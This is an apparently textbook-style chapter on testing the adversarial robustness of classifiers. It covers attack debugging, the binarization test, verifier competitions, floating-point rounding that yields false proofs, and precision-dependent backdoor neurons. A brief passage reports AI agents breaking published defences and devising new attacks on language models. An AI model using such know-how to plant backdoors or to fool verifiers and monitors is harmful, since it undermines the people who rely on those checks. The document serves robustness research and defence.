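At an L-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey. A CIFAR-10 model gives that grey picture one label, so its robust accuracy on a balanced test set is at most 10%. At a limit of 1, the attacker can turn any picture into any other, so robust accuracy is zero for every model that gives more than one answer. If measured robust accuracy levels off at 30% as the limit increases, the attack is missing failures.

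A tester has to increase the step size along with epsilon. Twenty steps of 0.01 can change a pixel value by at most 0.2, so an attack with those settings would fail this check even on a fragile model.

Pintor and colleagues used AutoAttack's two versions of Auto-PGD to attack six models from recent papers, five of them from RobustBench, with no limit on how much the attack could change a picture. On every model, the attack failed on at least two of ten pictures, and on one model it failed on all ten. They called all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong for most of them because ten pictures are few and AutoAttack also has two other attacks. But the result shows that good general-purpose attacks can get stuck even when there are many pictures within reach that the model gets wrong.

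Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. An attack that succeeds with huge changes may still miss a small one at 8/255.

### Has the search finished?

If an attack stops after ten steps while its loss is still improving, more steps would probably find more failures. Pang and colleagues used ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to test a defence that combines several deliberately different networks. Pintor and colleagues measured the defence's robust accuracy as 48% with that attack and 0% with 100 steps.

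Plotting the loss against the number of steps usually makes this visible. Pintor and colleagues also turned it into a number. Their attacks minimise a loss that is low when the model is wrong, so the program records the lowest loss so far after each step and calculates

D = (lowest loss ten steps before the end − lowest loss at the end) / (total fall in the lowest loss)

The search counts as unfinished if D is 1% or more. For example, if the lowest loss is 2.0 at the start, 0.53 after step 90 and 0.5 after step 100, D is 0.03/1.5, or 2%, and the attack needs more steps. A flat curve does not prove that the search worked, because a search stuck on a masked gradient also has a flat curve, as with the rounded classifier, where the loss never changes.

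### Six indicators of a failed attack

The convergence measure is one of six indicators that Pintor and colleagues built into a debugging tool for attacks. Each checks for one kind of failure and comes with a suggested fix.

| What goes wrong | How the tool detects it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the component responsible |
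| The loss is too erratic to follow | It varies by 10% or more, on average, across 100 points very close to the picture | Average over random draws or nearby points |
| The attack program discards a success | The search found a failure on the way but ended elsewhere | Return the best point of the whole run |
| The search stops too early | D is 1% or more | Use more or larger steps |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The altered picture fools the substitute model but not the real one | Include every component |
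| The search gets stuck | An attack with no limit on the change fails | Change the loss |

The tester checks the first two on about ten pictures before running the attack, because either would make a full run a waste of time. The tester checks the next three after the run, and the last one if the attack still fails without a clear reason.

Pintor and colleagues found that four of the most widely used Python attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, contain PGD code that returns only the final position. This code can discard a success found earlier in the attack, the mistake that would hide the failure in the curved classifier. On one defence, the original attack had discarded a success for 33% of the pictures.

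They then re-tested seven published defences on 100 pictures each, first with the original attack and then with the repairs that the indicators suggested.

| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training that pushes the scores to extremes | 95% | 1% |
| Activation that keeps only the largest values | 67% | 9% |
| Random transformations of the picture | 32% | 0% |
| Several deliberately different networks | 48% | 0% |
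| Detector for altered pictures | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% |
| Extra "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

An undefended network (0% robust accuracy) and an adversarially trained one (48%) triggered none of the indicators, which suggests that the tool does not flag every evaluation. The results are weaker evidence that it would work on new defences, because Pintor and colleagues chose the seven defences after other researchers had already shown that their evaluations were wrong. They also warn that an evaluation can pass all six checks and still overestimate robustness.

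The experiment also shows why a tester can't replace these checks with a standard attack. On the detector, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced robust accuracy to 3%, but the same attack with the DLR loss left it at 68%. On the other defences, neither loss was consistently better.

### Planting a failure for the attack to find

All the checks so far look for symptoms of a weak attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test the attack directly by running it on a model known to have an adversarial example near every test picture. If the attack misses these examples, it is too weak. The method resembles mutation testing, except that the fault is planted in the model and the program being tested is the attack.

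Their *binarization test* keeps the whole network except its last layer, so whatever hinders the attack in the original model is still there. For each test picture x, the procedure is:

```
inner    = x and many random pictures well within ε of x
boundary = one or more random pictures at distance exactly ε from x
pass all of them through the network, without its last layer
train a new last layer that answers 0 for inner and 1 for boundary
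if it does not separate them perfectly: skip this picture
run the original attack on the new two-class model, starting at x
record whether the attack found a picture within ε with answer 1
```

Every boundary picture is an adversarial example by construction, because it lies within the limit and the model classifies it differently from x. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds. If it succeeds on 60 of 100, the model's robustness cannot explain the 40 failures. Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

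The test is too easy if the new last layer gives answer 1 to a large region around x, because random guessing will then find that region. The tester therefore tries about as many random pictures as the attack made queries and compares the two success rates. More inner pictures make the test harder, and more boundary pictures make it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack succeeds almost always. If the attack doesn't reach that success rate on any version, or if random guessing does about as well, the attack has failed the test.

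They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11. The other two were new findings:

- One defence had reported 60.15% robust accuracy, but its attack scored only 0.04 on the test. The cause was a bug in the evaluation code. The network contained batch normalisation, layers that rescale their input with averages taken from the data. The code should have frozen these averages after training, but it left them free to change, so the attack changed the model while searching it. With the averages frozen and 75 steps of PGD where there had been 20, the attack scored 1.0, and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.
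- The other defence rejected suspicious pictures with a detector, which its attack had ignored. The defence had reported 99% robust accuracy, and an adaptive attack reduced this to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of pictures, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack was correct, but the program made it move each picture away from the label that the model had predicted instead of the true label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it, which raised the score. The binarization test can't detect this mistake because its two-class model always labels the starting picture correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the mistake to an integration bug, where a correct function receives the wrong input.

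Failing the test does not show that a defence is weak either. Even the improved attacks that broke four defences fell short of the required score, so stronger attacks may exist. The test is also designed for networks with an ordinary last layer, so researchers have to adapt it for other designs.

Evaluations failed in 7 of 9 cases in 2018, 13 of 13 in 2020 and 11 of 13 in 2022. These samples were not random, and the groups had reason to pick defences that looked doubtful, so the figures can't be used to estimate what share of all published evaluations is wrong. They do justify doubt about any defence whose only evidence is that a standard attack failed, especially since, as of 2022, adversarial training and its variants were the only defences to have withstood later attacks without a proof.

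### The same attack in different libraries

A tester who downloads an attack relies on somebody else's code. To measure how much this matters, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original authors' code. The study ran them on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, and allowed each implementation at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture.

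They scored each one by its robustness curve. A good attack pushes the curve down quickly and leaves little area under it. As a reference, they used the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found for each picture. The score is

optimality = (R − area under this attack's curve) / (R − area under the reference curve)

where R is the model's clean accuracy multiplied by the epsilon at which the reference curve reaches zero. For example, a model has 80% clean accuracy, and the reference reaches zero at 10 grey levels, so R is 8. If the area is 2 for the reference and 5 for the attack under test, its optimality is (8 − 5)/(8 − 2), or 50%.

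For L1 changes on CIFAR-10, the original code of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, and the version in the ART library scored about 26%. The main difference was that ART by default starts the search from five random points instead of one, so it uses up its allowance of passes before it has tried the smaller limits. With unlimited computing time, the gap would probably be smaller. For L-infinity changes on ImageNet, however, the original code scored 39.1%, and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that these two versions used different losses.

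They also found coding errors in several libraries. One attack crashed unless its starting points already fooled the model on every picture, and two others tried to read or write beyond the end of an array. These errors are less dangerous than the differences in default settings, because the tester will notice a crash, while a weak attack just returns a high robust accuracy.

No single attack matched the reference everywhere, which supports using several attacks together. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise practitioners to examine an attack's code before using it. A quicker precaution is to run the attack first on a public model whose robust accuracy is well known, and look for the cause if the result is several points too high.

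### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" case

Both kinds of mistake, an attack that is too weak and one that is too strong, occurred in the evaluation of one defence. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a way of making image classifiers robust without adversarial training. The network receives several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise added. Extra classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest value across the layers from all of that class's values. The class's final score is the third-highest of the resulting values. This is meant to prevent an attacker who fools one or two layers from deciding the outcome.

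The defence's designers reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, close to the best results from adversarial training. They also started from a blank image and changed it without limit until the network classified it as a cat. The result had cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful and that an attack could follow them.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the published code and first confirmed the result, measuring 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The higher reported CIFAR-10 figure came from larger models with unpublished training code. They then tested the evaluation, and the original attack scored only 60% on the binarization test. A plot of the loss around an image was full of sharp spikes and became much smoother when they fixed the random noise.

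Their adaptive attack had five stages:

1. They ran PGD for 500 steps, which alone reduced robust accuracy to 54.0% and 34.6%.
2. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that easier model, and tried the resulting pictures on the real one.
3. They averaged the gradient over several random draws.
4. They took a few more PGD steps on the real defence, starting from the pictures found so far.
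5. They repeated the last stage several times for the pictures that still survived.

The paper, published in November 2024, reported a final robust accuracy of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the defence gave almost no protection.

Fort then tried to reproduce the attack with his own program, which tracked the size of every change, and got different results. The fault was that every round of PGD after the first started from the picture altered in the previous round. Each round correctly kept its changes within 8/255 of its starting picture, but not necessarily of the original.

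```
faulty:   repeat 20 times:  x′ = PGD(start at x′, stay within ε of x′)
correct:  repeat 20 times:  x′ = PGD(start at x′, stay within ε of x)
```

The changes therefore accumulated. Fort measured a change of about 8 grey levels after one round, 15.8 after two, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. After 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255, more than half the full range. One picture from the faulty code differed from its original by about 83 levels, which is plainly visible. The first author, Jie Zhang, confirmed the mistake on 10 December 2024, and the senior author, Tramèr, publicly acknowledged it two days later.

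Zhang and colleagues have since corrected their paper. The table gives the robust accuracy from each evaluation.

| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Adaptive attack with the faulty limit | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Corrected adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Fort's attack on a stronger version of the defence | – | over 20% |

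The correction does not change the verdict much. The 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about what guessing would give, and on CIFAR-100 the defence keeps less than a third of the robust accuracy that AutoAttack had measured. Fort is right that some robustness remains on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%. His own higher figure, which he called preliminary, does not contradict the lower one because it comes from a stronger model that combines all 54 layers of the network. Some of the remaining dispute is about altered pictures that also mislead people.

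The cat-like pictures were poor evidence that the defence did not mask its gradients. An attack with no limit on the perturbation could follow the gradients, but the spikes stopped an attack limited to 8/255 from doing so. The defence would therefore have passed the check that increases epsilon, even though it masked its gradients at 8/255, the limit that mattered.

The bug in the attack is harder to catch with the checks in this section, because they are all meant to detect attacks that are too weak. An attack that breaks the limit will pass most of them. The near-zero result also fitted a long record of broken defences, which may be why the attackers did not question it. A simple safeguard is to use one script to make the altered pictures and another to score them. The scoring script, which can be very short, loads the original and altered pictures, confirms that no value has changed by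 more than epsilon or left the range from 0 to 1, and runs the unmodified model. AttackBench also measures the distances itself instead of relying on those the attack reports.

### Evaluations by AI agents

AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code by itself, can now do much of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on defences from published papers and on simplified versions written as exercises for students. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered versions, with changes within the usual limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences.

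The difference came largely from the state of the research code. For an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tracked one model's progress on 51 implementations of real defences. It got 31 to run in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, and broke 11 with a multi-step attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. The tracked model never found the remedy when a defence masked its gradients, so the agents were weakest at the step where human evaluators had also gone wrong most often.

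Those results are from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The best single model in the earlier version broke 21% of the real defences, and a newer one in the published version broke 30%. In 2026, *Claudini* let agents devise their own attack methods against language models. The agents started with more than 30 existing methods and a program that scored each attempt, and they found new methods that outperformed all the existing ones on several targets. Some agent benchmarks have outdated designs. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses the one-step attack as its main gradient test, although one-step attacks were among the worst performers for L-infinity changes in AttackBench.

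When an agent reports that it has broken a model, the two-script method can confirm this in minutes. A report that it found nothing is much harder to trust. Before accepting such a report, a tester can use the binarization test to plant a failure in the model and check whether the agent's attack finds it.

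## Proving that no failure exists within a bound

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, showed that even strong attacks can miss many failures. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at a few chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else. AutoAttack and a PGD search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each both missed 206 of these planted failures. The failures were hard to find partly because they lay just across the border between two classes. In one network, whose inputs ran from −1 to 1, changing each input value by about 0.00026 was enough to restore the right answer.

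A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that no such point exists. It calculates limits on what the network can return for the whole perturbation set at once, so a failure cannot escape by being small. The share of test pictures with a valid proof is the *certified accuracy*. Since an attack gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, the two figures enclose the true one:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

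This holds only if the verifier is *sound*, meaning that every property it reports as true is true (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). A *complete* verifier can also prove every true property, at least with unlimited time.

### Interval bounds

For each picture, the verifier has to show that the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, stays above zero. Take an invented network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

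m(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x

ReLU replaces only negative numbers with zero, so for positive x the last two terms cancel and the margin is 0.5. For negative x the margin is 0.5 − x, which is larger. The smallest margin is therefore 0.5, and the network is safe.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the calculation:

```
x        lies between -1 and 1
ReLU(x)  lies between  0 and 1
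-x       lies between -1 and 1
m(x)     lies between 0.5 + 0 - 1 = -0.5  and  0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5
```

The lower limit is negative, so the verifier cannot prove that the network is safe, even though it is. A margin of −0.5 would need ReLU(x) to be 0, which requires x to be zero or less, and −x to be −1, which requires x to be 1. The method produces this impossible margin because it lets the two terms vary independently, although both depend on x.

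The answer is still sound because the calculated range contains the true one, from 0.5 to 1.5. Interval arithmetic is also fast, taking about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. But in a deep network, each layer's excess width carries into the next, and the final range is usually far too wide to prove anything unless training has kept it narrow.

### Tighter bounds and branching

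Better methods carry formulas in x through the network instead of plain ranges. For any slope a between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is never less than a × x. Substituting this into the margin gives

m(x) ≥ 0.5 − (1 − a) × x

For x between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is lowest at x = 1, where it equals a − 0.5. With a = 0 the limit is −0.5, no better than before. With a = 0.5 it is 0, and with a = 1 it is 0.5, the exact answer. The verifier can choose the slopes by gradient ascent, raising the proven limit step by step, much as an attack raises the loss.

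In a network with thousands of neurons, even the best slopes often leave a gap. The verifier can then use *branch and bound*, which divides the problem into cases. In the example, it would treat x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 separately. When x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and the margin is 0.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. When x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is x and the margin is exactly 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is safe.

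Splitting only the range of x would also work here. Plain interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0.5 − h on a positive piece of width h, so pieces of width 0.25 give a proof. But halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture would produce 2^3,072 pieces. Verifiers therefore usually split the input only when a network has few inputs, and otherwise split on neurons. Each split neuron still doubles the number of cases, so 30 could give more than a billion. The verifier drops a case as soon as its bound is positive, which removes most of the work on easy pictures but little on hard ones. The general problem is NP-complete for common networks, and no known method is fast on all of them.

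### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools competed in July 2026 on computers rented at the same price. The main track had 24 sets of problems, with 467 networks and 3,373 questions. Each question gave a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool could answer with a proof or a counterexample. The main track had 16 sets a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

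| Tool | Place | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of questions solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised slopes with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck uses similar techniques, and its two developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, runs PGD and then tries linear bounds, without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the winner's additional techniques help mainly with proofs.

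The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an older design for classifying photographs. Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, since some of the VGG-16 questions allowed changes to only a single pixel, and a network in another set has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Two image classifiers for CIFAR-100 had between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The two vision transformers, a type of network now dominant in much of image processing, had fewer than 80,000 parameters and a clean accuracy of only about 60% on CIFAR-10. They were tested with changes of just 1/255.

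The people who proposed the questions chose them for difficulty, so the 93.8% is also not the share of pictures on which a typical network is provably robust. For the transformers, they removed every picture on which PGD found a failure and every picture that a simple verifier could already prove safe.

### Certified and attacked accuracy at the same epsilon

One set of competition problems gives a better idea of how long a proof takes. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a method that rewards tight interval bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture. The table covers the four CIFAR-10 networks.

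| Epsilon | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |

The last column adds the undecided pictures to the certified ones, because a verifier with more time might prove anywhere from none to all of them safe. At 2/255, widening the network raised its clean accuracy but more than doubled the number of undecided pictures, so the results don't show whether the wider network is more or less robust. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 pictures across all six networks, and those alone would occupy one machine for almost 35 days.

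At 8/255 the undecided share is small, so no attack could move the certified network's measured robust accuracy far from 36%. At the same epsilon, the RobustBench leader keeps 73.71% under attack, and the plain adversarially trained network that Croce and Hein re-tested keeps 44.04%. Even if attacks overstate the leader's robust accuracy, the true figure would have to be about half as high for the certified network to be more robust. The certified network is weak mainly because its training had to keep the bounds narrow enough to prove anything at 8/255, which left its clean accuracy some 30 points below that of the plain adversarially trained network.

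A tester can therefore have a guaranteed robustness figure for a weak model or an unproven figure for a much better one. The guarantee is more useful when epsilon is small, because less accuracy is lost, and when someone has to show a regulator that particular inputs are safe.

### Randomised smoothing

Another method, *randomised smoothing*, needs only a network's answers and no bounds on its layers, so it works for networks of any size. It turns the network f into a new classifier g. To label a picture, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on the copies and returns the most common answer.

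Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g keeps its answer for every change whose L2 distance is below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

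The formula works because a change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If that distance is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the answers' shares can't differ much. In the worst case, a change of length d lowers the leading answer's share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. At d = 0.5, the leading answer could fall from 90% to 61% while the runner-up rises from 10% to 39%. At d = 0.64, both could reach 50%, and the guarantee ends. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

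An L2 radius of 0.64 on a CIFAR-10 image covers any change of up to almost three grey levels in each of its 3,072 values, since 0.64/√3,072 is about 2.9/255. Covering changes of up to eight grey levels (8/255) would take a radius of 1.74.

Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the program must estimate it by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the leading class, the program would conservatively use a lower limit of about 0.87, which holds with 99.9% confidence, and assign the remaining 0.13 to the runner-up. The radius then shrinks to 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies give the leading class, the program can certify a radius of at most about 1.23, and 100,000 copies would raise this maximum only to about 1.9. More noise gives larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise, so g gets more of them wrong.

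The guarantee applies to g, and f itself may be as fragile as ever. Users therefore have to run g, which takes many passes per picture. Unlike the bounds above, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

All of these proofs describe arithmetic with real numbers, but a computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, 15 gives 0.9375 and the slightly larger 15.0000029 gives 0.93749994. A proof that relied on SoftSign never decreasing would therefore not hold for the program, even if it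 were valid for the formula.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point rounding errors to find failures in networks that a verifier had declared safe. They trained two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, and checked them with the complete verifier MIPVerify. For each of 32 pictures per network, they lowered the brightness until the verifier could only just prove the picture safe. They then used the verifier to find the allowed change that came closest to fooling the network, and added random changes of around 0.0000002 per pixel value until rounding changed the network's answer.

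Jia and Rinard tried this attack on five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, 320 cases in all, and found real adversarial examples in 82. Of these, 32 came from Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors than the others. The attack relied on pictures they had dimmed until the verifier could only just prove the network robust on them, so the result doesn't suggest that a quarter of all proofs fail. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) went further and found adversarial examples for unaltered test pictures within their certified radius.

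The looser verifier CROWN was safer in one respect. It proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too wide to reach the edge. Jia and Rinard then built a network to make CROWN give false proofs too. They warn against proving a slightly larger epsilon to absorb the rounding errors, since nothing guarantees that it will. Better remedies are to round every bound outwards, in a way that matches the program that will run, or to restrict the network to coarse steps so that rounding errors disappear.

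Rounding seems to change few answers on networks that nobody has tampered with. When Manino and colleagues translated competition problems into C programs, 206 of the 208 problems with a known failure still had one. This is only indirect evidence about proofs, because it concerns failures, not networks that a verifier had declared safe.

### Backdoors that depend on the computer

Rounding becomes a larger problem if an attacker supplies the network. Adding 1 to 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic gives 2^24, because the format has no room for the extra digit. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is therefore 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, while 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 is 1 in both.

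Szász and colleagues built neurons from sums like these into a digit classifier, so that its behaviour depended on the computer. With one such neuron, the classifier got 98.11% of test digits right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. With another, whose output depended on the order of addition, it got 0.11% right when it received digits one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten, on the same graphics processor with the same library.

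They then ran ten verifier setups on 100 digits for each network. Every setup caught the easiest of the three neurons that detect order, but none reliably caught the hardest one or the neuron that detects precision. The hardest neuron never fired in any of the eight computing environments they tried, so its danger is theoretical so far. Several of the verifiers allow for rounding, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact real-number answer. A deployed program that computes in a different order can produce an answer outside those bounds.

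Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds hold for the deployed program if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. That is realistic for a fixed chip in a car but much harder for a service that runs operations in parallel in a changing order. A team that trained its own network is at less risk from neurons planted to exploit a mismatch than one that downloads weights from a stranger.

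### Bugs in the verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and have ordinary bugs too. The planted failures of Zhou and colleagues can expose these bugs, because a verifier that reports a proof that such a point is safe must be wrong. Three well-known tools reported such proofs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. Both use the library auto_LiRPA, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When windows overlapped, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no error message.

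Comparing the two tools would not have exposed this fault, because both had it. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases. Marabou reported proofs that no failure existed for 90% of the planted failures in one transformer and all of them in another. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with an outside solver, but have not found the exact cause.

Competitions used to rely heavily on tools contradicting each other to expose false proofs, so a false proof went unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample. The 2026 competition included problems with planted failures, and a tool lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a right one. Agate came last with 955 wrong or incomplete answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The organisers also tightened the rules on rounding. A counterexample must now lie exactly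 within the allowed inputs, and if it meets the output condition only to within 0.0001, it earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

A stronger safeguard is to prove the verifier's own code correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does this for fully connected ReLU networks using Dafny, a language for writing programs together with proofs of their behaviour. The certifier first calculates a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change with its input, then uses that limit to check each answer. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

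### Verifying the program code directly

Software verifiers, which engineers use on device drivers and other C programs, account for the rounding of each operation, so they avoid the gap between formula and program. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right verdict for each program from its construction, exhaustive testing or a known counterexample.

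With 900 seconds of processor time per program, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC solved 162 without a mistake. The researchers all help develop ESBMC, though they ran it unchanged. PeSCo declared 10 faulty programs safe, which is a more dangerous error than a false alarm.

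On average, the tools solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but fewer than 10% of the problems in each group about whole networks. CBMC was the only tool that solved any of the 296 problems about control networks, and it solved 80. ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 problems about one family of specially built networks, and ten of those 16 involved networks with layers only four neurons wide.

An earlier version of the benchmark has improved the tools. ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts because of a bug in an unrelated part of its code. Its developers found the bug only after the benchmark appeared, and the next year's version gave no wrong verdicts. Progress since then has been uneven, with 231 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones in 2025, then 114 right and none wrong in 2026.

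## Testing the program that runs the model

A model with sound weights can pass every test described so far and still fail in use if its inference code has a bug. Software verifiers still can't handle the code of most whole networks, so a team that deploys a classifier usually has to test the program by running it on inputs.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

Before a classifier receives a photograph, other code decodes the file and resizes the picture, and libraries do this in slightly different ways. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* that these differences alone could change the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 1% to 5%.

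Converting a model for a phone or server changes the network's arithmetic. Many teams also *quantise* the model, which here means storing its numbers as 8-bit integers with only 256 possible levels. To place the levels, the converter runs a few hundred *calibration* pictures through the network and records the range of each layer's outputs. If a layer's outputs lie between 0 and 10, the levels are 10/255, or about 0.039, apart. An output of 3.01 then becomes 3.02. An output of 12 from a later picture becomes 10, because there is no higher level. Different calibration pictures would have given different levels and therefore different errors.

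Even without quantisation, an answer can depend on the order in which the program adds numbers, as in the digit classifier with planted neurons. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows this in a large language model. Such a model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. The lab asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

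The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. When the lab switched to routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for another inference program.

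With chat models, the inference code also has to turn the conversation into a single text, with markers that show whose turn it is. The code that does this is the *chat template*. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the open-source inference program vLLM. The test consisted of 4,000 requests, some of which call for the model to use an outside tool such as a search engine. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and vLLM produced 218. The engineer found three faults:

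- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the user's text and did not answer it.
- vLLM turned empty messages into lists, and the template printed the raw list into the conversation.
- vLLM's parser threw away tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format.

After Moonshot repaired the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these calls by restricting which tokens the model can choose.

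Sampling settings can also differ between services. The program divides the scores by the *temperature* before turning them into probabilities. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the highest-scoring token has a probability of 67% at temperature 1 and 87% at temperature 0.5. *Top-p* limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), Moonshot traced a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for one Kimi model to wrong sampling settings.

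### One image classifier after four conversions

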